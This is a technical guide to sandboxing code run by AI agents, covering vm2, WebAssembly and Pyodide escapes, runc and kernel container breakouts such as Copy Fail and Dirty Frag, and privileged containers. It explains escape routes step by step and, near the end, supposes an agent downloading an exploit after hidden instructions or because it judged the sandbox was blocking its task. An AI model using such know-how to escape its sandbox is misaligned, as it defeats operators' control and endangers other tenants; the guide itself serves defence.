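The words "sandbox" and "VM" prove nothing. An older edition of Node.js' *VM (Executing JavaScript)* used "sandbox" for any separate set of global variables and added that the term "does not confer any security guarantees". Better evidence is in the product's settings, its dependencies and its behavior:

- The documentation says that code runs "in-process", "locally" or "in your environment", and names no container, virtual machine or WebAssembly runtime.
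- The main security setting is a list of allowed or forbidden modules, imports or functions.
- The list of installed packages includes vm2 or RestrictedPython, or the source code loads Node's vm module.
- The untrusted code can call the application's functions directly or receive its live objects.
- When the code runs a long calculation, the application's own process uses the processor time and no new process appears. WebAssembly can look the same, so this test only narrows the possibilities.

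A product with such a sandbox may still be usable if its whole process runs inside a stronger boundary. Several vm2 users in the 2023 thread already ran it in a separate, more restricted process. Even with this setup, the operator should assume that generated code can read everything in that process, including its environment variables, and keep other users' data and long-lived passwords out of it.

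## WebAssembly and Pyodide for code that only computes

Unlike vm2, WebAssembly can run untrusted code inside an application's own process without exposing the application's live objects. It suits code that takes data, computes a result and returns it, but not most of what a coding agent does at a command line.

Compilers can translate C, Rust and other languages into WebAssembly. A program in this format is called a module, and a runtime compiles it to machine code and runs it. All major browsers include a runtime. The Bytecode Alliance develops Wasmtime, a common runtime for use outside the browser.

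### What a module can reach

The runtime confines a module in four steps:

1. It checks the code before running it and rejects a module that mixes up data types or calls a function that doesn't exist.
2. It reserves a block of memory for the module. Every memory address in the module's code is a distance from the start of that block. The list of which function called which stays outside the block, so the module can't tamper with it.
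3. It connects the functions the module needs from outside, called imports, to functions the host program supplies. If the host supplies no function for reading files, the module can't read files, as shayon.dev explains.
4. It runs the module and stops it at any attempt to use memory outside the block.

Many programs need files, a clock and perhaps a network. WASI, the WebAssembly System Interface, is a standard set of functions for using them. A module can open files only in the folders that the host program passes in. A developer can also pass in files as read-only.

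### One out-of-range read

WebAssembly allocates memory in pages of 65,536 bytes. Suppose a module has one page, which the runtime placed at address 8,192,000 in the host process. The module can use addresses 0 to 65,535.

The module now tries to read four bytes at address 70,000. If the runtime added the two numbers without checking the address, the processor would read from 8,262,000, where the application might keep a password. So the compiled code first adds the length of the read to the address and compares the result with the size of the block. Since 70,004 is more than 65,536, the runtime stops the module and returns an error to the application. A four-byte read at 65,534 also fails, because its last two bytes would fall outside the block.

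Doing this comparison at every access takes time. Wasmtime can often skip it by surrounding the block with guard pages, which are ranges of addresses with no memory behind them. An access to a guard page makes the processor raise a fault, which the runtime turns into the same error. NixOS's *Wasmtime segfault or unused out-of-sandbox load with f64.copysign operator on x86-64* advises against turning guard pages off, because they can limit the damage from a compiler mistake that the comparison misses.

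The confinement works only if the compiler produces the right comparison, the runtime handles memory and data properly, and every function the host supplies does only what the developer intended.

### Wasmtime's record in 2026

All three kinds of mistake turned up in Wasmtime in 2026. On April 9 the project published 12 advisories, three times as many as in all of 2025. According to Bytecode Alliance's *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026), two were critical, as many as in the project's earlier history.

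The flaws below break isolation. Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-34971* and *CVE-2026-34987* describe the two critical ones. The sources for the three file flaws are Crichton's *Upcoming Security Release for Wasmtime on 2026-05-21* (2026), JuliaLang's *JLSEC-2026-1368* and RustSec's *Filesystem sandbox escape when paths or symlinks contain trailing slashes*.

| Flaw | Severity | What a module could do | Who was exposed |
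|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-34971 | Critical | Read and write any memory in the host process | Users of the default compiler, Cranelift, on ARM processors, with certain settings |
| CVE-2026-34987 | Critical | Use memory before or after its own block | Users of the optional compiler, Winch; demonstrated only on ARM |
| Opening a file in a mode that empties it | High | Erase a file despite a ban on writing | Programs that pass in files without write permission |
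| Hard links and renaming | Medium | Overwrite a file passed in as read-only | Programs that pass in read-only files |
| Trailing slashes in file paths | High | Get past the limits on which files it can use | Programs that pass in folders |

In CVE-2026-34971, the process in the worked example failed because the compiler produced two calculations of what should have been one address. A module could pass the check with a permitted address and then read from a different one. JuliaLang's *Wasmtime* reports that the flaw affects only modules with 64-bit memory, and only if the protections against Spectre, a processor side-channel attack, are turned off. Those protections are on by default, so neither critical flaw affected an installation with default settings.

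The file flaws needed no unusual compiler or processor. Judging by this year's advisories, code is more likely to escape a default Wasmtime installation through the file functions than through a flaw in the memory checks. GCVE's *GHSA-55F3-3QVG-8PV5* (2024) describes a similar file flaw in Wasmer, another runtime, that let programs follow a link out of the folder they had been given. The safest option is therefore to pass in no folder, or else a disposable copy of the files. If a module needs to read an original file, the host process should run under an account that can't write to that file.

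Other April flaws exposed smaller amounts of memory. Two allowed out-of-bounds reads or writes while Wasmtime converted text between formats, and two low-severity flaws leaked data.

Many of the remaining advisories concern crashes or wasted resources. Three of the April flaws stopped the host program. Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-34944* describes a fourth, in which the compiled code read eight bytes too many, which could crash the program but never showed the module the extra data. The releases of February 24 and April 30 fixed only crashes and resource exhaustion, according to Crichton's *Upcoming Security Release for Wasmtime on 2026-02-24* and *Upcoming Security Release for Wasmtime on 2026-04-30* (2026). A crash exposes no secrets, but if many customers' modules share a process, one customer can interrupt everyone else's work.

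Wasmtime's developers used AI models to find 11 of the 12 flaws from April. A group of agents searched the code, then tried to reproduce each suspected bug with a working test. The search lasted three weeks and found nothing new in the third, which suggests that those tools had found all they could in the parts of the code they examined.

The search also exposed gaps in the project's other defenses. The developers had mathematically verified Cranelift's rules for producing machine code, but had not updated the proof for changes in version 32. When they updated it, the verification flagged CVE-2026-34971 too. They also had no continuous fuzzing (automated testing with large numbers of generated inputs) on ARM, the processor type in current Macs and many cloud servers.

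Anyone can point similar tools at an old release, so an application that includes Wasmtime needs its security updates promptly.

### Pyodide's bridge to JavaScript

Models often write Python for calculations, and Python needs an interpreter. Pyodide is the standard Python interpreter compiled to WebAssembly. It supports data packages such as NumPy and pandas, and a developer can add it to a JavaScript application with a couple of lines of code.

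Emscripten, the set of tools that builds Pyodide, also generates a layer of JavaScript around the WebAssembly module. This layer imitates parts of an operating system, including an in-memory file system. It also contains functions that take text from inside the module and run it as JavaScript outside. Pyodide adds a Python module named `js` that lets Python code use JavaScript objects directly. In a web page, this is useful because it lets Python change what the page displays.

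The memory checks can work perfectly while code crosses this bridge, because calling a supplied function breaks no WebAssembly rule. The real boundary is therefore around the process that runs the JavaScript:

- **In a browser**, the code gets the same access as the page's own scripts. It can't open the computer's files, but it may be able to read the page's data and act as the logged-in user.
- **In Node.js**, the code normally gets the files, programs and environment variables available to the application.
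- **In Deno**, another JavaScript runtime, the code gets only the permissions the operator granted when starting the process, for example to read files or use the network.

Products that run Pyodide on a server have tried to close the bridge to JavaScript by blocking particular Python modules and functions. In *Sandcastles, Not Sandboxes*, Tokarev and Pearl (2026) tested seven products and escaped from all of them. Each had left Python's `ctypes` module available, which lets Python code call C functions, including the ones in Pyodide that run text as JavaScript. They could also recover blocked imports by following links between Python's classes, much as attackers do in restricted Python.

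### The n8n and Grist escapes

The workflow tool n8n ran its users' Python in Pyodide under Node.js. It blocked the `js` bridge and the usual function for running commands, but not `ctypes` or an internal Pyodide function that ran code where the blocks didn't apply. *N8Scape (Pyodide sandbox escape)* (Tokarev and Itach, 2026) shows that either gap let a user run commands with two lines of Python.

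This is CVE-2025-68668, rated 9.9 out of 10 for severity. NVD's *CVE-2025-68668 Detail* lists versions from 1.0.0 up to but not including 2.0.0 as affected. An attacker needs an account that can create or edit workflows, which many employees may have. The commands run with the n8n process's privileges, so if n8n is in a container, they start inside that container. They can still do serious harm there because the container usually also holds n8n's database. Tokarev and Itach describe how an ordinary user could edit the database to become an administrator and access all of the organization's stored credentials.

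n8n's fix was to stop relying on Pyodide. Corgea's *n8n Vulnerable to Arbitrary Command Execution in Pyodide based Python Code Node* reproduces the advisory, which explains that version 1.111.0 introduced a separate process for ordinary Python as an option and version 2.0.0 made it the default.

Grist, a spreadsheet with Python formulas, had the same weakness. A malicious document could run programs on the server when somebody opened it. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-24002*, Pyodide on Node.js "does not have a useful sandbox barrier". The vulnerability's severity score is 9.1 out of 10, but it affected only installations set to use Pyodide. Tokarev (2026), in *Cellbreak*, warns that an attacker could take over a hosted service with many customers, but reports that Grist's own hosted service uses gVisor, so the warning doesn't directly apply there.

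Grist 1.7.9, released on January 20, 2026, runs Pyodide under Deno instead. Setting `GRIST_PYODIDE_SKIP_DENO` to 1 removes this protection, so anyone running Grist for untrusted documents should check that setting after upgrading. Tokarev and Pearl found that even with Deno, Grist's configuration let escaped code read environment variables, where operators often put passwords.

### Agent tools that gave up Pyodide

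Several developers of agent tools have withdrawn their Pyodide sandboxes altogether.

| Tool | Where Pyodide ran | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| langchain-sandbox | Deno | LangChain archived it in January 2026 |
| mcp-run-python | Deno | Pydantic archived it in January 2026 |
| smolagents' optional WebAssembly executor | Deno | Hugging Face removed it in the first half of 2026 |
| Terrarium | Node.js | Cohere archived it with one escape unfixed |

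LangChain now recommends sandbox services or the code execution that model providers offer. Pydantic states in *MCP Run Python* that there is "no safe way to run Python within pyodide" at a reasonable speed.

Three of the four ran under Deno, so its permissions aren't enough on their own to contain the code. The smolagents executor granted permission to start programs because agents needed it for their tools, and escaped code inherited that permission. Tokarev and Pearl report that in langchain-sandbox, a command started through Emscripten's layer wasn't subject to Deno's rule on starting programs. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp-Run-Python package* lists a network permission broad enough for code to contact services on the same machine.

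Code can also do harm without leaving the JavaScript process. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2628* (2026) explains that Python code running in mcp-run-python, an MCP server, could replace one of the server's other tools, such as a file reader, with a version that also sends the files to an attacker. The model would keep using the tool. No fix exists, and OSV advises people to stop using the package.

Deno's future is also a concern, because its team will support the runtime for only one more year, as Willison reports in *59 posts tagged “sandboxing”*. Cloudflare announced in October 2026 that the team was joining the company. Node.js has had its own stable permission system since January 2025, but Willison notes that it can only turn network access on or off, not limit it to chosen sites. A server that has to keep Pyodide should run it in a separate process inside a stronger boundary, as with vm2.

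### Running Python without the bridge

Python can also run in WebAssembly without Pyodide or JavaScript, using an interpreter compiled for WASI and run in Wasmtime. According to shayon.dev, Python's developers support WASI well enough that a failure there holds up a release.

*Running Python code in a sandbox with MicroPython and WASM* (Willison, 2026) describes a small sandbox for plug-ins and data transformations. It runs MicroPython, a reduced form of Python for small devices, in a 362 KB WebAssembly module. Wasmtime limits the module's memory and the number of operations it can run, called "fuel", so an infinite loop ends when the fuel runs out. The application can supply chosen functions to the code, and variables persist between runs, so an agent can build up an analysis in stages.

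Willison asked GPT-5.5 to break out of the sandbox, and it failed. One model's failure is weak evidence that the sandbox is secure. He calls the package an alpha and wouldn't recommend it to anyone unwilling to take a significant risk. The design is still sounder than Pyodide on Node.js because the code can reach only the functions that the application supplies, and a developer can review each one.

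### Which agent tasks fit

A task fits if it can run in one process, using data the application passes in. Most software development fails this test.

| Task | Suitable? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations and formulas | Yes | They need only input values and a result |
| Plug-ins and data transformations | Yes | The developer can supply a few narrow functions |
| Data analysis | Often | The packages must exist for WebAssembly and the data must fit in memory |
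| Test suites | Rarely | Many start other programs, threads or a database |
| Native builds | No | They run compilers and other tools as separate processes |
| Package managers such as npm and pip | No | They need downloads, an ordinary file system and often build tools |

panel-live's *Known Limitations*, the documentation of a tool that runs Python in web pages, lists no threads, no subprocesses and a 2 GB memory limit under Pyodide. PyMode's *Limitations* describes similar restrictions for Python compiled for WASI, including no ordinary network sockets. Version 314.0 of Pyodide, released in June 2026, added experimental support for sockets, but only under Node.js.

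Compiled packages are becoming easier to get for Pyodide. Its maintainers used to build and host more than 300 of them. Willison (2026) reports in *Publishing WASM wheels to PyPI for use with Pyodide* that, since Pyodide 314.0, a package's own developers can publish a WebAssembly build on PyPI, Python's main package site. A package that contains compiled code still won't work without such a build.

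Some Python test suites run in Pyodide. cibuildwheel, a tool for building Python packages, has an experimental option that runs a package's tests in Pyodide under Node.js. It is meant to check that the package works in WebAssembly, not to contain hostile tests. Tokarev and Pearl showed that a malicious test could escape into the build machine, which may hold the credentials for publishing the package.

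Startup time depends mostly on what has to load. Morph's *WebAssembly Sandbox* (2026), a vendor's comparison, lists a startup time of 1.5 milliseconds and memory use of 8 MB for WasmEdge, one of the smaller runtimes. These figures exclude loading a Python interpreter. LangChain put the delay for its Pyodide sandbox at a few seconds per run, which erases WebAssembly's usual speed advantage over a container. An application can avoid repeating the delay by keeping the interpreter running, but one task's data may then still be in memory when the next begins, so it should reuse an interpreter only within a single user's session.

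Pydantic's replacement for its Pyodide sandbox, *Monty*, avoids the delay by supporting only a subset of Python. It is an interpreter written in Rust and starts in microseconds. It is more like the small interpreters that suit formulas and filters than a WebAssembly sandbox, although Willison has also run it inside WebAssembly for a second layer of isolation. These figures cover only startup, and heavy calculations may run more slowly than in ordinary Python, so a developer should time a typical job before choosing.

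A coding agent can use WebAssembly for one tool, such as a calculator or a data-analysis function, while its shell runs in a container or virtual machine. The tool needs no access to the project folder or the agent's credentials, because the agent can pass it only the data for each calculation.

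## Plain containers and how they have been escaped

Unlike WebAssembly, a container can run an agent's compilers, package managers and test suites, because it runs ordinary Linux programs on the host's kernel. Code has escaped from containers mainly through bugs in the software that sets up the container and bugs in the kernel.

### How runc builds a container

Linux has no single feature called a container. Docker passes the developer's request to runc, which combines several kernel features in roughly this order:

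1. It starts a process in new namespaces, so the process gets its own list of processes, its own network interfaces and its own table of mounted folders.
2. It puts the process in a cgroup, with whatever limits on memory and processor time the developer has set.
3. It mounts the container's files. An image consists of read-only layers, for example Debian with Python on top. A file system called overlayfs stacks these layers under an empty writable one. When a program changes a file from the image, overlayfs first copies the file to the writable layer, so the image stays as it was.
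4. It makes this stack the process's root folder and mounts /proc, a folder of virtual files through which the kernel reports on processes and accepts settings. Some of those settings affect the whole machine, so runc covers the sensitive files or makes them read-only.
5. It removes most of root's powers, applies the seccomp filter and the labels of AppArmor or SELinux (kernel modules that enforce extra access rules), and starts the developer's program.

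Docker normally starts that program as root but leaves it only 14 of the 41 Linux capabilities. The program can change file owners and install packages inside the container, but it can't mount a disk, load code into the kernel or set the clock. Unless the operator has turned on a user namespace, the kernel still treats the program as the host's root user when checking file ownership, and several escapes depend on this.

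Docker sets no memory limit by default, so an operator who wants the cgroup to stop a runaway test suite has to choose one.

### What the shared kernel exposes

Those five steps all depend on the kernel working correctly, and the code in the container can keep sending requests to that same kernel. MITRE's *MID-015*, a guide for designers of embedded devices, calls containers a weaker form of isolation than virtual machines because a kernel typically has a larger attack surface than a hypervisor.

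Docker's default filter allowed about 300 system calls in 2020, but that count understates how much of the kernel is exposed, because one call can lead to very different parts of it. For example, the `socket` call usually opens a network connection, but with another argument it gives access to the kernel's encryption service, which few programs in containers need.

The number of known kernel flaws is large and hard to interpret. Linux's developers have issued the kernel's CVE numbers themselves since February 2024, and they assign one to almost any bug fix that might affect security. They issued more than 3,000 that year, compared with a few hundred in 2023. The increase is due far more to the new policy than to any decline in code quality. Many of the bugs can only cause a crash or are in drivers that a given machine never loads.

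The number of valid reports is a better sign of the current pace. According to InfoQ's *Copy Fail and Dirty Frag* (2026), kernel maintainers told Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, that their security lists were receiving five to ten a day and that reports written with AI had gone from noise to legitimate findings. Carlini had found five kernel vulnerabilities, one of them 23 years old, by running Claude Code on each source file in turn. Only a few such bugs will allow a container escape, but operators have to expect more of these than in the past.

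### Escapes through the container runtime

While runc sets up a container, it has full root privileges on the host and handles files that came from the image or that code in the container may have changed. The best-known runtime escapes all exploit this. Sarai (2025), in *runc container breakouts via procfs writes*, disclosed the three most recent runc flaws in the table. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit, also in the table, gives containers access to the host's GPUs.

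| Flaw | Made public | How code could get out |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2019-5736, runc | February 2019 | When runc entered a container to run a command, code inside could overwrite the host's copy of runc, which the host later ran as root |
| CVE-2024-21626, runc | January 2024 | runc left a host folder open during setup, and an image could choose that folder as its working directory |
| CVE-2025-23266, NVIDIA Container Toolkit | July 2025 | A helper running as root on the host obeyed an environment variable from the image and loaded a library that the image supplied |
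| CVE-2025-31133, runc | November 2025 | runc covers sensitive files with the container's null device; if a link had replaced the device, runc mounted the link's target as writable |
| CVE-2025-52565, runc | November 2025 | The same substitution worked on the container's console |
| CVE-2025-52881, runc | November 2025 | Code in the container could redirect what runc wrote, so that security labels never took effect or the text went into a kernel setting |

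The November flaws let an attacker write to files in /proc, which can be enough to take control of the host. One of those files names the program that the kernel starts whenever another program crashes. The kernel runs this program outside every namespace, with full privileges on the host, so an attacker who edits the file can make the host run a program of their choice as root.

The risk to a coding agent's host depends on what the agent is allowed to do. According to Sarai, the November attacks work only if someone starts a container with a custom mount configuration, so a developer who runs only trusted images is safe from them. But a Dockerfile, the instructions Docker follows to build an image, can also contain such a configuration. An agent that writes Dockerfiles and has the host's Docker build them can therefore meet this condition even if nobody downloads a suspicious image. CVE-2019-5736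 required only that someone run a command in a container that already held hostile code, and a tool that keeps one container open and sends each of the agent's commands into it does this constantly. Any runc release from the past few years includes the fix for CVE-2019-5736.

Running the container's program as an ordinary user, or in a user namespace that doesn't map the host's root user, prevents CVE-2025-31133 because the kernel then blocks the write to /proc. AppArmor's default profile would also stop it, but an attacker could first use CVE-2025-52881 to remove the AppArmor label. For CVE-2025-52881, Sarai recommends rootless containers, in which runc itself has fewer privileges.

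The maintainers already knew that writes could be redirected and had publicly discussed this as future work. They were building a thorough fix when other researchers reported the flaw. The eventual fix took more than 20 patches. Two other runtimes, crun and youki, had similar flaws. The developers of LXC, an older container system, don't treat such bugs as security issues, because they consider any container without a user namespace fundamentally insecure.

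CNCF's *runc container breakout vulnerabilities* (2025) lists a severity of 7.3 out of 10 for both CVE-2025-52565 and CVE-2025-52881. Sarai cautions that these scores reflect runc's own threat model, and that the same flaws would probably score much higher for Docker or Kubernetes, which accept requests over a network.

A 2026 flaw of this kind was in software that runs above the runtime. Before version 0.186, Daytona's system for running agent-written code in sandboxes used the name of a storage volume to build a path on the host without checking the result. OSV's *CVE-2026-54319* (2026) describes how a name that contained steps up to parent folders could mount any host folder into the sandbox. GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Daytonaio/Daytona package* (2026) states more cautiously that this could happen "in principle". The severity score is only 4.2, but keeping runc up to date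 would not have helped, because runc would have mounted the wrong folder as instructed.

### Dirty COW and Dirty Pipe

A kernel flaw can be worse, because the attacker doesn't need an unusual image or a careless mount. Code in a correctly configured container can exploit the flaw by making permitted system calls that the kernel mishandles.

Dirty COW (CVE-2016-5195) was a flaw in Linux's copy-on-write mechanism, which gives a program a private copy of a memory page when the program first tries to change it. If a program discarded the copy at the right instant, the kernel would write to the original instead, even if the original belonged to a file that the program could only read. Exploiting this race condition usually took many attempts. The bug had been in Linux since 2007 and was fixed in October 2016.

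Dirty Pipe (CVE-2022-0847) let a program overwrite the in-memory copy of a read-only file without having to win a race. A pipe carries data from one program to another. To save time, the kernel can put a page from the page cache directly into a pipe instead of copying it. Because the kernel failed to clear a flag, data later written to the pipe could overwrite that cached page. The security company Datadog used the bug to demonstrate a container escape, and researchers reused that demonstration four years later.

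### Copy Fail, four bytes at a time

Theori, a security company, disclosed Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431) on April 29, 2026. Its AI tool, Xint Code, had found the flaw from a single operator prompt after scanning the kernel's encryption code for about an hour.

The kernel lets ordinary programs use its encryption routines through a special kind of socket. A program can feed data to this socket with `splice`, a system call that passes data along without copying it. If the data comes from a file, the encryption code receives the page-cache page itself. This was safe as long as the code only read its input. In 2017 a developer changed the code to work in place, so that input and output could share the same memory. One routine, which handles sequence numbers for the IPsec network protocol, also writes to memory that it uses as disposable scratch space. *Copy Fail* (Im, 2026) explains how an attacker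 can make that memory a cached page of a file, so that the routine writes four bytes of the attacker's choice into it.

The attacker needs only read permission for the file. Each write changes four bytes, but the attacker can repeat it at other positions to replace as much of the file as necessary. Theori's demonstration changed the cached copy of `su`, a program that runs as root and normally asks for a password before opening a root shell. The altered version opened the shell without asking for a password. The 732-byte Python script worked without modification on Ubuntu 24.04, Amazon Linux 2023, Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10.1 and SUSE 16.

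The change never reaches the disk. After a normal write, the kernel marks the cached page as "dirty" and later saves it, but Copy Fail bypasses the code that does the marking, as Theori explains. A scanner that compares files on the disk with known good copies therefore finds nothing wrong. The altered page is lost when the kernel drops it to free memory or the machine restarts, and the kernel then loads the original contents from the disk. This doesn't undo anything that the attacker did as root in the meantime.

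### Why the write crosses containers

No namespace divides the page cache, so two containers that open the same underlying file get the same cached pages.

Containers on one machine often open the same files, because the container software stores a layer only once when several images include it. In Im's example, one container runs hostile code in the standard Python 3.12 image, and another on the same computer runs a payment service built on that image. The containers can have different names, owners and permissions, but both read Python's library files from the same layer.

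Normally this sharing is harmless. If code in the first container edits a library file, overlayfs makes a private copy for that container and leaves the shared one unchanged. But overlayfs makes the copy only when a program requests write access, and Copy Fail writes its four bytes into the shared page without requesting it. When the payment service next imports that library, it runs the attacker's version.

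An attacker may not need to break into a container first. Im's example uses Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines in units called pods. An account with permission to create pods, which many automated build systems have, could start one from the victim's base image and ask for it to run on the victim's machine. Kubernetes' access rules might give that account no rights over the payment service, but they don't cover the page cache.

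### From a pod to root on the host

Altering another container's files isn't yet an escape to the host. For that, the attacker needs a file that the host itself runs as root and that code in a pod can read. The host's copy of runc is one. The attack that Im describes starts from an ordinary pod with no special privileges:

1. An administrator, or something automatic, runs a command in the pod. runc enters the pod to start it.
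2. While runc is there, the hostile code finds it in the list of processes and uses /proc to open the program file behind it, which is the host's own copy of runc.
3. The code uses Copy Fail to replace the beginning of runc's cached copy with a small program of its own.
4. The host runs runc again, perhaps to start someone else's pod, and so runs the attacker's program as root.

The second step was possible because of how the developers had fixed CVE-2019-5736. Their first fix made a fresh copy of runc in memory each time, so that code in a container could never touch the original. To save memory, they later replaced the copies with a read-only mount of the host's file, whose cached pages all the containers could share. The mount blocked ordinary writes, but a later flaw made it possible to change the cached pages without an ordinary write.

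Im ran the attack on a machine in Amazon's managed Kubernetes service and got a command line on the host. The machine ran Bottlerocket, an operating system Amazon builds for running containers. In *copy.fail*, obormot describes another escape, this one on Talos Linux, a minimal system for Kubernetes. Removing unneeded programs from the host doesn't protect against this kind of flaw, since any host that runs containers still has a kernel and a container runtime.

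Patching the kernel removes the flaw. A seccomp filter that stops code from opening the encryption socket also blocks the attack. Im lists gVisor and virtual machines as effective defenses because the code inside them doesn't share the host's page cache.

### Dirty Frag, eight days later

On May 7, the researcher Hyunwoo Kim published Dirty Frag, two flaws that also allow writes to cached pages. One (CVE-2026-43284) is in the kernel's IPsec code, and the other (CVE-2026-43500) is in RxRPC, a network protocol used by the AFS file system.

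The two flaws make up for each other's limitations. The IPsec flaw exists on most distributions, but an attacker must be able to create a namespace, which Ubuntu sometimes forbids. The RxRPC flaw can be exploited without creating a namespace, but it needs a kernel module that most distributions leave out and Ubuntu loads by default. Kim reported getting root on every major distribution he tested. Like Copy Fail, the attack doesn't depend on winning a race condition, and a failed attempt doesn't crash the machine, which would alert its owner.

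The University of Cologne's *Vulnerabilities CVE-2026-43284 ("Dirty Frag"), and CVE-2026-43500 ("Copy Fail 2"), and CVE-2026-46300* warned that administrators who had dealt with Copy Fail by disabling the vulnerable encryption module were still exposed. (CVE-2026-46300 is a further kernel flaw.) The new workaround was to disable three more modules, which breaks IPsec connections.

Flaws like these lasted for years in code that experts had studied closely. InfoQ suggests this is because reviewers of encryption code mostly check that the cryptography is correct, and the usual review isn't designed to catch the kernel writing to memory it shouldn't. If so, other parts of the kernel that modify memory in place may contain similar mistakes.

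### How much time patching left

Theori reported Copy Fail to the kernel's security team on March 23, and the fix entered the main Linux source code on April 1. But most people get their kernel from a distribution, and the major distributions began shipping the fix only in the days after April 29, when the attack script was already public. For a short time, even administrators who installed every update immediately would have had vulnerable kernels.

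Dirty Frag became public before any patch existed. Somebody broke the embargo, the agreed period of secrecy, and the maintainers of the distributions' security mailing list asked Kim to publish. AlmaLinux had test kernels ready the same day and production updates on May 8.

According to Borecraft (2026), Microsoft reported that somebody was already testing Copy Fail attacks by early May. US federal agencies had until May 15 to patch.

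Installing the fix can also be disruptive, because a new kernel normally takes effect only after a restart. Pennsylvania State University's computing institute found on the morning of April 30 that its research cluster was vulnerable and restarted the machines at once. Penn State ICDS's *Security Advisory 2026-04-30* (2026) records that this killed every running job. A restart takes a developer with one laptop only a few minutes, but a company that runs long agent tasks on shared machines needs a way to save their work and move them, or it will be tempted to put off the restart.

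### Daytona's account

Daytona develops sandbox software and rents out sandboxes, and different customers' sandboxes could share a host. When Theori disclosed Copy Fail, Daytona was partway through moving its hosts to a newer kernel. The hosts it had not yet moved were vulnerable.

Daytona tested the flaw on its own systems. Its *Security Update* (2026) reports that code in a sandbox could exploit the flaw and, on a shared runner, alter cached files that other customers' sandboxes would read. In the tests, Daytona saw no code escape to the runner itself through Sysbox, the container runtime that isolates its sandboxes.

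Within 12 hours of the disclosure, Daytona had fixed every vulnerable runner, either by installing a new kernel or by disabling the encryption module. It stopped accepting new customers until it had finished, so that nobody could open an account to attack other customers. As a precaution, it also replaced the runners' credentials. Its logs showed no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw.

Daytona responded quickly, and pausing signups was sensible even though it lost the company business. The finding about the host is less reassuring, because Daytona did its testing almost three weeks before Im published the route through runc, and failing to find an escape in a few hours doesn't prove that none existed. Whether the host was breached may not matter much to a customer anyway. If another customer can change the Python library that your agent imports, your code and credentials are at risk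 even if the host is intact.

E2B, a competitor, had nothing to fix. In *E2B Sandboxes Aren't Affected by Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431). Here's why*, Srnka (2026) attributes this to the design of E2B's sandboxes.

### Is a container a security boundary?

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on autonomous agents on August 20, 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems took unauthorized actions. According to Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the agency wants agents to always run in a sandbox. The NCSC grades compute isolation on a scale from an agent sharing a machine with other work, unisolated, to an agent on dedicated hardware. It also encourages organizations to use several layers of isolation and check their configuration regularly.

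A plain container is one layer, somewhere in the middle of that scale. The NCSC wants more than this for agents because an agent may itself find a weakness in its sandbox and use it to get out, as Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* also reports. Older UK government advice on cloud services, *Cloud security guidance separation*, describes a hypervisor as the typical way to keep customers apart, with separate physical hardware in some cases.

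Im goes further and writes that work needing hard isolation should never rely on containers. Casey Ellis of the security company Bugcrowd, quoted by InfoQ, names three kinds of system as most exposed to Copy Fail: sandboxes that run model-generated commands in containers, Kubernetes clusters with several tenants, and build servers that run code from strangers.

The usual reply is that these warnings compare containers with virtual machines, when many developers are choosing between a container and no isolation. A post on longform.social accepts that a kernel exploit can escape a container but objects to the conclusion "therefore don't bother". It argues that default Docker doesn't strongly separate parties who distrust each other, but that a hardened configuration does.

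If an agent in a container runs a deletion command with the wrong path, host files outside the mounted folders survive. Much ordinary malware can't reach those files either. A malicious package that searches the usual folders for SSH keys and browser passwords finds none, though it can still steal anything in the project folder. Neither case involves an attack on the kernel, so an up-to-date container handles both about as well as a virtual machine would.

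Copy Fail makes the claim about hardened containers harder to defend. Hardening helps when it happens to remove the vulnerable part of the kernel. An operator who had blocked the encryption socket in March would have been safe from Copy Fail in April, but few had a reason to block it. Eight days after Copy Fail, Dirty Frag used different parts of the kernel.

Ordinary malware may also become more likely to escape containers. Many older kernel exploits depended on a race condition or one exact kernel version, and a failed attempt could crash the machine, so they were poorly suited to a malicious package meant for thousands of different computers. Copy Fail fits in 732 bytes and works almost everywhere. An agent with internet access could also download a public exploit itself, if it followed hidden instructions to do so or decided that the sandbox was blocking its task.

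So the choice depends mainly on whose code is running and what else is on the host. For a developer working on a familiar project, on a machine that holds no one else's data, a promptly patched container is a reasonable boundary and far better than none. A service that runs code for strangers on shared machines needs a separate kernel for each customer. It can still use containers, since MITRE notes that designers can combine them with virtualization. Cloud providers now sell this combination. *AWS Rolls Out Nitro Sandboxes to Give Containers Their Own VM Security* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports that AWS introduced Nitro Sandboxes, which put a virtual machine boundary around containers, in November 2026.

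### Keeping a plain container patched

Updating the image doesn't update the kernel, because the image doesn't contain one. A developer can rebuild every image each night and still be running them on a kernel from last year. The parts that need attention are all on the host:

- The kernel, followed by a restart. Until then the old one keeps running, even if the package manager lists the new version as installed.
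- runc, which usually arrives with updates to Docker or the distribution. For the November 2025 flaws, the fixed releases are 1.2.8, 1.3.3 and 1.4.0-rc.3. Distributions sometimes add a fix to an older version, so the distribution's own notice, such as Ubuntu's *USN-7851-1* (2025), is a better guide than the version number alone.
- The NVIDIA Container Toolkit, if containers use the graphics processor.

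On a Mac, Docker containers use the kernel in Docker's Linux virtual machine, which updating Docker Desktop can replace but updating macOS does not. An escape through Copy Fail would give the attacker root in that virtual machine rather than on the Mac, although the attacker could still reach any Mac folders shared with it.

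## Container settings that hand over the host

Several common settings switch off a container's isolation and let code inside it take over the host. Patching the kernel and runc doesn't prevent this, because the code uses features that work as designed. Marchand and colleagues estimate that a security professional could escape through the most direct ones, such as privileged mode or an exposed Docker service, in under half an hour. They associate these mistakes with developer tools and hastily built agent prototypes.

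### Privileged mode

Docker's `--privileged` option removes most of the restrictions that runc applies at the end of its setup. According to a copy of Docker's reference manual hosted by Co-op Cloud, the container gets every Linux capability and access to all the host's devices. It also loses the default seccomp filter and the AppArmor and SELinux restrictions, and it can write to kernel settings that are normally read-only.

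One of those devices is usually the host's disk. Root in the container can mount it and then read or change any file. The container still has its own namespaces, so its process list looks the same as in a properly isolated container.

Trend Micro's *Why Running a Privileged Container in Docker Is a Bad Idea* gives the usual reasons for using one: running a Docker service inside a container, automating builds and controlling hardware. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *KubeCap* that developers also often grant too many permissions because working out which one a program lacks is tedious.

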